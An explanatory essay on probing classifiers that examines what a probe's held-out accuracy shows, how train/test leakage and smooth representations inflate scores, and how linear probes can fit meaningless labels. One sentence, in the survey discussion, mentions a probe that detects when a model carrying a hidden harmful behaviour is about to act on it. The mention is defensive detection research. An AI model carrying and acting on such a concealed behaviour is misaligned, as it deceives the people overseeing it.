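# Probing accuracy: category information or smooth representation?

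## What a probe's accuracy measures

Probing is a method for studying what happens inside a neural network. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of steps, and its state after each step is a long list of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Researchers record these numbers for many inputs whose label they already know (noun or verb, true or false, cat or dog). They then train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the numbers alone. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the property. Neuroscientists draw the same kind of conclusion from recordings of brain activity and call the method decoding.

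That conclusion can be wrong even when the score is close to 100 per cent, and the reason lies in what the score measures.

### From activations to a score

Activations are the outputs of a network's individual units. A layer of 768 units produces 768 activations for each input (in a language model, for each word or piece of a word). Together they form a vector, a point in a space of 768 dimensions, which is the representation of the input at that layer. In brain research, the representation is the vector of readings at one moment, with one number per electrode or per voxel (a small cube of tissue that a scanner measures as a unit).

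Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear probe the form it still has. For a representation $h$, the probe computes

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each category, so $Wh + b$ gives every category $c$ a score $s_c$, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

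$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p_c$ over the training examples, where $c$ is each example's correct category. With 12 parts of speech and 768 activations, the probe has 9,216 weights and 12 constants to fit. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio suggest thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points of the network at once. The word "linear" refers to the weighted sum, which makes the boundary between any two categories flat, a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in 768.

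A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is almost uninformative. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can split $d + 1$ points in any way unless they all lie in one hyperplane, so with few examples and many activations, a probe can fit even meaningless labels perfectly. Perfect fits also occur in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports a test on six datasets and 28 layers of a language model, in which a linear classifier perfectly separated the training examples in 152 of the 168 combinations. Researchers therefore report accuracy on data held out from training. Alain and Bengio also preferred the held-out figure, and warned that if a probe has enough features to fit random labels, its measurements become "entirely meaningless".

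### Accuracy, chance and the majority class

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe assigns to the correct category. It is easy to interpret when the categories are equally common but can mislead when they are not. *How to evaluate an agent's behavior to infrequent events?* (Straube and Krell, 2014) applies a classifier that recognises 90 per cent of positive examples and 70 per cent of negative ones to data with four negatives for every positive. Its results per 100 examples compare with those of some very simple rules as follows.

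| Rule | Positives right (of 20) | Negatives right (of 80) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 18 | 56 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Always answer "negative" | 0 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Guess "negative" 80% of the time | 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Toss a coin | 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The majority-class baseline always predicts the most common category. Its accuracy here is 0.80, higher than that of a classifier that has clearly learned something. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing the share of correct answers within each category and averaging those shares.

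Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is computed from the probe's scores before any cut-off turns them into answers. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting as half. The data in the table contain 1,600 pairs of one positive and one negative example. A rule that gives every example the same score ties on every pair, so its AUC is 0.5.

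Chance level is the expected score of a rule that ignores the activations, and the table lists three candidates for plain accuracy. *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space*, a study of brain–computer interfaces, gives formulas for two of them. If the larger of two categories makes up a share $p$ of the data, always guessing that category scores $p$, and guessing in proportion to the class frequencies scores $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Whether a reported "68 per cent, well above chance" is meaningful therefore depends on which chance level the paper used. With two categories, every rule that ignores the activations has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy.

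A score above chance reflects how easily a flat boundary can separate the categories, rather than how much information a layer holds about them. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so no layer can hold more information about the category than the raw input does. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, the held-out error was 0.99 on the raw pixels and fell almost steadily to 0.31 near the output. The pixels already contained the information, and the later layers made it easier to decode with a flat boundary. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) likewise explain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a linear probe tests whether information is linearly decodable, and that its failure does not prove the information absent.

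### Four claims on one number

Researchers use a high score to support at least four claims, which get stronger as they go:

1. The label is *predictable* from the activations: a probe of a stated kind beats a stated baseline on held-out examples.
2. The activations *separate* the categories: the boundary also works on new groups of examples (other recordings, other texts, other words), beyond what closeness to the training examples gives.
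3. The network *computed* the distinction, and did not merely pass along something already plain in the input.
4. The network *uses* the distinction to produce its output.

A probe's accuracy measures only how well information can be predicted from a model's activations. The most discussed gap is between predictability and use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a language model has to return one of many candidate values. When the model gave the wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer still found the right one 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The model was not using that information in its answer on those trials.

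In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the claim that the brain represents whatever information can be decoded from its activity the "decoder's dictum". They argue that it is false because researchers rarely know which information a classifier relies on. Decoders read the direction of visual motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex than from the area called MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all.

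The label may also be easy to read directly from the input, in which case a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network computed the distinction. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) revisited several well-known probing studies and tested how well a simple description of the input text did at the same task. One study reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The role-played users had been told to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the model inferred them. Other results were much stronger evidence. Probes for the truth of a statement, trained on comparisons of numbers, reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where the text-only classifier was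 at chance.

Even a rise in probe accuracy from one layer to the next need not reflect anything the network has learned. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training, when all its weights were random, and the error still fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) therefore makes a considerable leap when it takes the success of linear probes in the early and middle layers as showing that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" there.

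A probe's accuracy measures how well categories can be predicted from a model's representations, which is easily confused with how separated the categories are. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors in a model's input, treats the two as the same when it says that a linear probe succeeds only if the correct and corrupted representations are linearly separable. This is true in the narrow sense that if a probe gets every held-out example right, a flat boundary divides those examples. But the boundary's success may depend on the particular examples on either side, and the categories need not form two regions with a gap between them. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares probes with cluster analysis and points out that a probe can divide the data even where the points are spread evenly, because it has the labels.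 *The Knowing-Saying Gap* also tests its probes on types of error left out of their training, which bears on separation in a way that the ordinary held-out score does not.

### How probing spread

Probing is slightly older than its name. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method in language research, traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represented words in the systems of the time. Soon afterwards, other groups trained classifiers on the hidden states of translation systems to find out how much syntax a network learns without having any built in. Alain and Bengio proposed the same method for computer vision around the same time. Probing appealed to researchers because it let them test each layer for information about tense, word order or sentence length, whereas a network's performance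 on its own task gives one number for the whole system.

Belinkov found that researchers often took a probe's high accuracy as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of information, without defining these terms. He gives the example of a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. To judge such scores, some studies compared them with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, and some with the scores of probes trained on simpler representations, such as word embeddings. Others used the same network with randomised weights, and probes trained on it often did surprisingly well. Later proposals include selectivity, which is how much better a probe does on the real labels than on random labels built to resemble them.

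Belinkov's survey reports mixed evidence on whether networks use the information that probes find. One group changed a language model's activations in the direction its probe indicated, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Another group removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing a property with a high probing score did not always cause a large loss in performance.

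In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use essentially the 2016 definition of a probe and say that high accuracy means the property is decodable. They consider it a misuse to infer that the model relies on the property, and they recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for experiments that intervene on the network. They are more positive about using probes for detection, where prediction may be all that is needed, and describe a probe that detects when a model with a hidden harmful behaviour is about to show it, with an AUC above 0.99.

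The survey's list of appropriate uses for probes opens with establishing that a property "is encoded". This is a stronger claim than that the property is decodable, but the survey moves from one to the other with little explanation. Its recommended standards include control tasks, simple probes, causal tests, and repetition across random seeds and data splits, but no rule about which examples may be on opposite sides of a split.

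The rule for splitting data into training and test sets can greatly change a probe's accuracy. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a probe trained to tell whether a passage conflicts with a language model's stored knowledge. The dataset consists of pairs of almost identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one example from a pair in the training data and the other in the test data, and held-out accuracy at one layer was 0.244. Keeping each pair on one side of the split raised accuracy at that layer to 0.56. Guessing between two answers would score about 0.5, and 0.244 is too far below that to be bad luck. The probe was giving test examples the labels of their near-copies in the training data, which were the opposite of the correct labels.

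The twins revealed the mistake because they had opposite labels. In most data, examples that lie close together, such as neighbouring moments of a recording, sentences from one document, or repeated uses of one word, have the same label. Related inputs also tend to have similar representations, a property called smoothness, so relying on near-copies raises the probe's score. The majority-class baseline, balanced accuracy and the AUC don't protect against this, because they guard against rules that ignore the activations, and a probe that matches test examples to their neighbours uses them. A high score on held-out data therefore doesn't rule out that the probe only exploited closeness between training and test examples.

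## Four ways in which a label can be constant

Near-copies in the training data raise a probe's score only when the copies have the same label. A label can be constant in four ways, and high accuracy means something different in each. The label can stay the same across a whole dataset, across nearly all of it, or within each recording or document. It can also vary in the probing data even though it had a single value in the data that trained the network.

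### One label for every example

Suppose that every word in a dataset has the label "noun", and that a linear probe has 12 parts of speech to choose from. Set all the weights in $W$ to zero, the constant for "noun" to 20 and the other constants to zero. The scores no longer depend on the representation $h$, and for every input the softmax gives

$$p_{\text{noun}} = \frac{e^{20}}{e^{20} + 11} \approx 0.99999998.$$

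This bias-only solution gets every held-out example right, and would do the same on random noise or the activations of another network. Training readily moves towards it because raising that one constant lowers the cross-entropy on every example.

Information theory leads to the same conclusion. The entropy of a label, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, measures how uncertain its value is, and it is zero when one value has probability one. The mutual information between the label and the representation $h$ is $I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h)$, the amount by which knowing $h$ reduces that uncertainty. It can't exceed $H(Y)$, so for a constant label it is zero whatever the representation contains.

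When a label is constant, its mutual information with $h$ is exactly zero. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence. A probe's expected cross-entropy is never below $H(Y \mid h)$, so subtracting it from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, computes this bound and replaces negative values with zero. One of its probes was right 66 per cent of the time, where chance was 25 per cent, and still got a bound of zero. Its probabilities were poor enough that its cross-entropy was 1.307 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), above the label's entropy of 1.267.

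Neither balanced accuracy nor AUC can test here whether the probe tells categories apart. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each category, but 11 of the 12 categories have no examples, so their share is zero divided by zero. If the average leaves them out, the result is 100 per cent. AUC compares positive examples with negative ones, and there are no such pairs.

The perfect score is also not evidence that the representations are smooth. A probe with zero weights would get the same score whether they changed gradually from one moment to the next or jumped at random.

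A label can vary even though something that should determine it stays constant. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, gives the example of a probe for the position of a target object. If the target in the training data was always a red mug, a probe that outputs the mug's position will have a low error. The position changes from scene to scene, but the identity of the target doesn't, so the probe's output may not depend at all on which object the robot is meant to reach. The paper proposes changing the inputs that determine the label and testing the same probe without retraining it.

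### One label for nearly every example

If 980 of 1,000 held-out examples belong to category A and 20 to category B, the bias-only solution scores 98 per cent. Its loss is also low. If the two constants differ by $\ln 49 \approx 3.9$, the probe gives A a probability of 0.98 every time, and its cross-entropy equals the label's entropy, 0.098 nats. For two equally common categories, the same strategy would have a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats.

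A second probe finds 15 of the 20 B examples and wrongly assigns 30 of the A examples to B. Its accuracy is 96.5 per cent, lower than that of the probe that ignores its input. Balanced accuracy ranks the two correctly, at 0.86 for the second probe and 0.50 for the first. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same correction during training by giving both classes equal weight in the loss. In this example, each B would count 49 times as much as each A. The best constant answer is then a probability of 0.5 for each class, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats, so a probe can no longer achieve a low loss by ignoring the activations.

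However, half of the balanced accuracy now depends on 20 examples. Each one moves it by 2.5 percentage points, and the 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.05. That standard error assumes the 20 examples are independent. If they all come from two documents, the effective sample size is closer to two.

### One label for each group

Researchers often have one label for a recording that yields hundreds of representations. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) probed 24 speech models for the speaker's gender and accent. The models divide sound into short frames, and the researchers gave every frame the label of its utterance. The best-known dispute about such labels concerns brain recordings of people who saw images in blocks, with one category per block.

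Suppose ten men and ten women each contribute 100 frames. Each speaker's activations form a tight cluster, but the clusters are scattered, with nothing in common among the men's or among the women's. A random split puts 80 per cent of the frames in the training data, which leaves every speaker in both the training and test data. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 20 clusters in practically any way, so the probe can separate the men's clusters from the women's. Nearly every test frame then falls into a cluster that the probe has already learned to classify, and accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Accuracy would be just as high if each speaker's label had been assigned at random.

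A grouped split puts all of a speaker's frames in either the training data or the test data. If there are four speakers in the test data, each speaker's cluster falls on one side of the boundary or the other by chance, so the expected accuracy is 50 per cent. The 400 test frames amount to only four trials, and the probe would get all four speakers right by chance one time in sixteen.

Roll and colleagues put different speakers in the training and test sets where they could. They split collections without speaker information randomly, which they acknowledge may have inflated accuracy in the early layers. They report that gender is most decodable at 16 per cent of a network's depth in Conformers and at 28 per cent in Transformers. This comparison still holds if the inflation was the same for both families of models. But if Conformers make individual voices easier to tell apart in their early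 layers, the random splits could have caused their early peak for gender.

The groups aren't always obvious. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a random split put identical or nearly identical activation vectors, which short or formulaic responses can produce, in both the training and test data. A probe could then score well by matching a test vector to its copy in the training data. Treating each cluster of duplicates as a group removed this leak. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed a small language model's vectors for its vocabulary items, where one word may appear several times, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. In a random split, 37 per cent of the positive test items had such a variant in the training data. Keeping variants together lowered the median balanced accuracy only from 0.874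 to 0.841, but one category fell to exactly 0.500, which means its above-chance performance had come entirely from the variants.

Copying a label to every member of a group also raises the question of what the probe can reveal about individual members. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two models that write long chains of reasoning on hard mathematics problems. They labelled every step in a chain by whether the final answer was right or wrong, and trained probes on those labels. To find where a chain had failed, they restarted the model from many points along it and counted how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first from which that rate stays at or below 10 per cent.

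One method trained a probe on final labels and identified the failing step as the one where the probe's output dropped most. Its choice was within two steps of the true failing step in 30 per cent of cases, or 34 per cent when the probe also received statistics about the model's next-word predictions. A rule that used only the length of the chain, always choosing the step the same fraction of the way through, was within two steps in 48 per cent of cases.

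The copied label is only part of the explanation. In principle, a probe trained on it learns the chance of eventual success given the activations so far, and that chance can drop at the failing step. Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe on the failing steps, a label that varies within a chain. It scored 46.3 per cent, against 46.9 for the length rule, and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. They suspect that their estimates of the failing steps, based on a handful of restarts, are so noisy that they hide what the probes can detect. Another probe in the study, also trained on copied labels, detected wrong final answers with an AUC of 0.81, but this is not evidence that a probe can find the error.

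### When the split matters

Whether a related training example helps or harms depends on its label. Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, worked this out for classifiers that predict the next move in a conversation, such as a question or an offer. Let $\pi$ be the share of test examples with the same label as their neighbour in the conversation, $\Delta_{\text{same}}$ the average effect on their scores of having that neighbour in the training data, and $\Delta_{\text{diff}}$ the average effect on the rest. The overall effect is

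$$\Delta = \pi\,\Delta_{\text{same}} + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{diff}}.$$

In a collection of meetings, the neighbour's label agreed with the example's in a proportion $\pi$ = 0.232 of cases. The neighbour's presence raised a text classifier's log score by 0.221 where the labels agreed and lowered it by 0.072 where they differed. Weighted by how often each case occurred, these effects sum to about −0.004, so the overall score hardly changes although the classifier behaves quite differently. Leakage can only raise the probe's score when labels are constant within each group ($\pi$ = 1), while copying the neighbour's label only lowers the score when each example has a twin with the opposite label ($\pi$ = 0).

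The conflict probe in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* scored below chance in this way, on data that consisted of such twins. If 80 per cent of the rows go into training, about four in five test rows have their twin in the training set. A probe that always copied the twin's label and guessed on the remaining rows would score 0.10. The real probe scored 0.244, which is between that and chance, so it often copied the twin's label.

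The same leak can lower one probe's accuracy and raise another's. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) used probes to predict from a language model's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. In the first version of the paper, a probe that judged single replies scored 21.75 per cent, and one that judged the difference between two replies scored 84.5 per cent. Kirin concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison. But the two replies in a pair follow the same conversation and have opposite labels, so the first probe tended to give a test reply the label of its partner in the training data, which was wrong. The second probe was tested on rows derived from its training pairs. Swapping the replies reverses both the sign of its score and the correct answer, so a pair it has fitted in one order is also classified correctly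 in the other. When both replies in a pair are kept on the same side of the split between training and test data, the probes score 54.9 and 61.5 per cent, and Kirin has withdrawn the conclusion.

In other studies the choice of split made little difference, as the lower rows show.

| Study and probe | Kept together in the grouped split | Measure | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
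| *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, one layer | Two versions of an example | Accuracy | 0.244 | 0.56 |
| Kirin, single replies | Two replies to a request | Accuracy | 0.218 | 0.549 |
| Kirin, differences | Two replies to a request | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.615 |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), small neural network | Questions about one person | AUC | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, perturbation method | Questions about one person | AUC | 0.917 | 0.908 |
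| Subhnil and colleagues, smaller model | Attempts at one problem | AUC | 0.817 | 0.814 |
| *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Llama-3.2-3B | Versions of one problem | AUC | 0.995 | 0.992 |

The two rows from *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a paper on detecting false answers about scientists, use the same model and questions. The small neural network gained 14 points from seeing the same people in training, while the other method gained one. So the effect of a leak depends on the method as well as the data.

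*The Knowing-Saying Gap* found a difference of at most 0.003 in all five models it tested. Each of its arithmetic problems appears in a correct and at least one corrupted version, so recognising the problem doesn't reveal the label. The same was true of the conflict pairs, yet there the random split badly distorted the results. The contrast is probably due to signal strength. The arithmetic errors were detectable with an AUC above 0.98, so the probe had little to gain from the peculiarities of single training rows, while the conflict probe had almost nothing else to use at that layer.

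Leakage between training and test data can also distort other results while barely changing the AUC. Subhnil and colleagues usually had four attempts at each problem. When they split the attempts at random, 97.6 per cent of the held-out ones had another attempt at the same problem in the training set, yet the AUC was almost the same as with the grouped split. They also measured how much more often the probe missed failures caused by a single fatal step than failures that another attempt could have put right. In the smaller model, this difference was 0.085 with the random split and 0.037 with the grouped one. They had decided in advance to count only differences above 0.08 as an effect, so the random split would have produced a finding that the grouped split does not support.

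### One label in the network's training data

A label can also vary in the probing data but have only one value in the network's training data. Bias-only solutions then fail and grouped splits work as intended, but a high score still doesn't show that the network needed the distinction. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately built such networks in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*.

They started from MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs for training models to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They also made a set with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular objects (43,178). For comparison, they drew unfiltered samples of the same sizes. On each set they trained four encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a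 single vector. The probe, a small neural network, then had to tell past from present tense, or singular from plural, on other sentences in which both were equally common. The words that carried the label in the probe's training sentences did not recur in its test sentences, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

These are the results, in per cent, for an encoder that averages its states over the words of the sentence. Guessing scores 50.

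| Property | Encoder trained on ordinary data | Encoder trained with the property constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Across all four encoders and three properties, the largest gap was 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from outside the task, because the encoders started from word vectors already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, the averaging encoder's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But even with random vectors, holding tense constant made almost no difference (63.1 per cent against 63.8), and both scores were above chance.

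In a further experiment, they trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it far more often than chance. In smaller networks, the probe's accuracy dropped while task performance held steady, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

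Ravichander and colleagues conclude that networks encode properties "incidentally", and that researchers should not use probing to pinpoint what a model relies on. They think a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. They still consider probes useful for describing what a sentence vector offers to other systems that take it as input.

Tense was not perfectly constant in their data. They fixed only the main verb, so other verbs in a sentence could be in the present, and their automatic labels agreed with the standard ones only about 89 per cent of the time. These flaws are unlikely to explain the result, because if the encoders had learned tense because the task required it, removing most of the contrast should have lowered the scores by more than a fraction of a point.

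## What smoothness is and why it makes labels predictable

In the example of the twenty speakers, the probe scored well on a random split because each speaker's frames formed a tight cluster. A probe can also score well on such a split without clusters, if the representation changes gradually and the label changes rarely. Most test moments then have a close neighbour in the training set with the same label, even when the label is meaningless.

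### Smooth representations

Let $h(t)$ be the representation at time $t$. It is smooth in time if there is a constant $K$ such that, for all moments $s$ and $t$,

$$\lVert h(t) - h(s) \rVert \le K\,|t - s|.$$

This is a Lipschitz bound, and $K$ limits how fast the representation can change with $t$. The variable $t$ can also be a position in a text, a place in an image or a calendar year. The bound requires moments close in time to have similar representations, but it doesn't require distant moments to have different ones. For example, a constant representation satisfies the bound with $K = 0$, but it can't be used to predict anything that varies.

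Real activations contain noise and sudden jumps, so researchers usually measure an average instead. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) scales a language model's activations to have mean zero and mean squared length one, and defines the autocorrelation at a lag of $\tau$ positions as

$$c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_{T-\tau} \cdot h_T\right],$$

where $T$ is the last position in the text. Expanding the square shows how this relates to distance:

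$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_T - h_{T-\tau} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2c(\tau).$$

An autocorrelation of 0.9 therefore means a mean squared distance of 0.2, compared with 2 for unrelated positions. The paper found that autocorrelation grows with depth, which it attributes to deeper layers encoding more abstract variables that apply to longer stretches of text. Removing these persistent variables from the activations lowered the autocorrelation significantly, while removing a variable that doesn't persist did not. So if a probe for a document's topic does better in deeper layers under a random split, the reason may be the topic or anything else that stays the same throughout a document, such as its style.

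*Priors in Time* (2025) measures autocorrelation in two language models as the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of activations 5 to 20 positions apart. Cosine similarity can mislead if all the vectors share a large constant part. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (Stepurko and Laulainen, 2026) describes three successive layers in which the average similarity between atoms went from 0.165 to 0.392 and then to 0.061. The spread of the vectors around their mean hardly changed (7.2, 7.5 and 7.5), but the length of the mean vector went from 3.2 to 6.0 and then to 1.9.

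Some of the smoothness in brain recordings comes from the instrument. The blood-oxygen signal in a functional MRI scan peaks five to six seconds after the neural activity and takes about ten seconds to return to baseline, so readings a second apart largely reflect the same activity. Guest and Love (2017), in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, distinguish smoothness in time and space from functional smoothness, where similar stimuli have similar representations. A cryptographic hash function has no functional smoothness, since two nearly identical inputs get unrelated outputs. Neural networks with random weights have it, although it decreases with each added layer, so functional smoothness is not evidence of learning.

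### Smooth labels

A label can also be smooth over the representation, which means that few neighbouring examples have different labels. To measure this, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, build a graph that links each example to its nearest neighbours in the representation, with a weight $A_{ij}$ that is larger for more similar pairs. For one category, let $s_i$ be 1 if example $i$ belongs to it and 0 otherwise. The measure is

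$$\sigma(s) = s^\top L s = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2.$$

Here $L = D - A$ is the graph Laplacian, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the total weight of each example's links. Only pairs with different labels add to the sum, and each adds its weight, so a smaller sum means a smoother label. A label that is the same for every example has a sum of zero on any graph.

Unlike a Lipschitz bound, which constrains every pair of examples, the sum allows a few abrupt changes. *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020) extends the measure to several categories by summing the weights of all links between examples of different categories. According to the paper, heavy overfitting can also make this sum small. A network that has memorised its training labels may have moved those examples next to others with the same label, so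 the sum is weak evidence about new examples.

Label smoothness differs from clustering, in which groups of points have sparse regions between them. It also differs from linear separability, which requires only that a flat boundary divides the examples without error. The properties occur in different combinations:

| Points and labels | Is the label smooth? | Clusters | Linearly separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
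| Two distant clouds, one label each | Yes | One per label | Yes |
| Evenly spaced points on a line, with the label changing halfway | Yes | None | Yes |
| Four clouds at the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label | Yes | Two per label | No |
| 500 random points in 768 dimensions, with random labels | No | None | Yes |

*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) tests separability without training a probe. It merges training examples with the same label into larger and larger groups, as long as the convex hull of each group (the smallest convex region that contains it) doesn't overlap with that of a group with another label. If this leaves one group per label, flat boundaries can separate the categories. With 17 parts of speech, the method produced 17 groups for four of five language models and 1,487 for the fifth, RoBERTa-large. Yet a linear classifier fitted 99.97 per cent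 of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so the number of groups is very sensitive to a few points that are hard to separate. The method also uses the labels to form the groups, so 17 groups need not be 17 clusters with gaps between them.

### Ten blocks with meaningless labels

Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, evenly spaced along a smooth curve that never comes back close to itself. We divide it into ten consecutive blocks of 100 moments and give each block a random label. The moments form no clusters, and the labels have nothing to do with the representation. If the graph links each moment to the next, at most nine of its 999 links join moments with different labels, so the label is very smooth.

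A random 800 of the moments now become training data and the other 200 become test data. Each test moment gets the label of the training moment with the closest representation, which on this curve is also the closest in time. A test moment right beside a boundary has moments with its own label on one side and moments with the wrong label on the other, so by symmetry it gets the wrong label half the time. A moment one step further from the boundary has a neighbour from its own block on each side. It can get the wrong label only if both neighbours are test moments, which has a probability of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and then it does so half the time, so its error rate is 2 per cent. Another step from the boundary, the error rate is below 0.1 per cent.

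If $q$ is the share of moments in the test data, $c$ the number of label changes and $n$ the number of moments, adding up these errors on both sides of every boundary gives

$$\text{error rate} \approx \frac{c}{n\,(1 - q^2)} = \frac{9}{1000 \times 0.96} \approx 0.9\%.$$

That is about two mistakes in 200. If two adjacent blocks get the same label, there are fewer. With ten labels, guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time.

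Even with only 100 training moments, the error rate is about 4.7 per cent. The length of the blocks matters much more than the amount of training data. If the labels change every ten moments, the error rate rises to about 10 per cent, and if every moment has its own random label, nearest-neighbour prediction is no better than guessing. Noise in the recording makes labels harder to predict near the boundaries between blocks. If it makes the closest training moment equally likely to be any of the ten moments before or after the test moment, about 5 per cent of the predictions are wrong.

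A grouped split, which puts whole blocks into the test data, reveals the problem, as it did with the speakers. If a coin toss gives each block one of two labels, the expected accuracy is 50 per cent. This test is impossible if every block has a different label, because the test labels never occur in training.

Real recordings behave in much the same way. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attached electrodes to watermelons and decoded 40 meaningless block labels from the recordings with 88.78 per cent accuracy, where chance was 2.5 per cent (*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*). Smoothness raises scores for continuous quantities too. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for predicting brain activity from features such as a language model's activations, compares three ways of splitting two brain-scan datasets into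 training and test data. Splitting by shuffled moments gave substantially higher scores than splitting by contiguous stretches. Trimming the edges of the stretches lowered the scores further, because the first and last test moments of a stretch otherwise have close neighbours in the training data.

### When a linear probe can do the same

A nearest-neighbour classifier can follow a curve wherever it goes, while a linear probe has only flat boundaries. If every block has its own label, that is often enough. Suppose one direction in the representation increases steadily with time, as it would if a sensor drifted, and let the blocks end at $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_9$. Give block $k$ the score

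$$s_k = k\,t - (b_1 + \dots + b_{k-1}).$$

Then $s_{k+1} - s_k = t - b_k$, which becomes positive exactly when block $k$ ends. The correct block therefore has the highest score at every moment, and the probe needs only one dimension. The labels can be in any order because the calculation doesn't use their names.

With two labels shared among the ten blocks, a flat boundary has to cross the curve wherever the label changes. How often it can do so depends on how the curve bends. Take the curve

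$$h(t) = (t,\, t^2,\, \dots,\, t^d).$$

A linear probe's score is $b + w_1 t + w_2 t^2 + \dots + w_d t^d$, a polynomial of degree $d$ whose coefficients are the probe's weights. Such a polynomial can have up to $d$ roots, wherever one wants them. To make the label change at $r_1, \dots, r_k$, with $k \le d$, multiply out

$$(t - r_1)(t - r_2)\cdots(t - r_k)$$

and use the coefficients as weights, reversing all the signs if necessary. Suppose time runs from 0 to 1 and only the fourth and fifth blocks belong to category B. The label changes at 0.3 and 0.5, and $(t - 0.3)(t - 0.5) = t^2 - 0.8t + 0.15$. The probe needs the weights −0.8 and 1 and the constant 0.15, and its score is negative only in the two B blocks. Nine dimensions are enough for all 1,024 ways of giving two labels to ten blocks.

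Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) use this fact in a more general setting in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*. They study how many dimensions are needed to represent the columns of a table of plus and minus signs as fixed points, so that a flat boundary can separate the pluses from the minuses in each row. If no row changes sign more than $k$ times, $k + 1$ dimensions are enough. The extra dimension replaces the probe's constant.

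A language model's layer can have thousands of dimensions, while an experiment may have a few dozen blocks, so the dimensions alone would allow a linear probe to fit any labelling of the blocks. If the representation doesn't follow this particular curve, the result is only a guide, because a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions can pass through any $d$ points of a curve but may also cross it where the label doesn't change.

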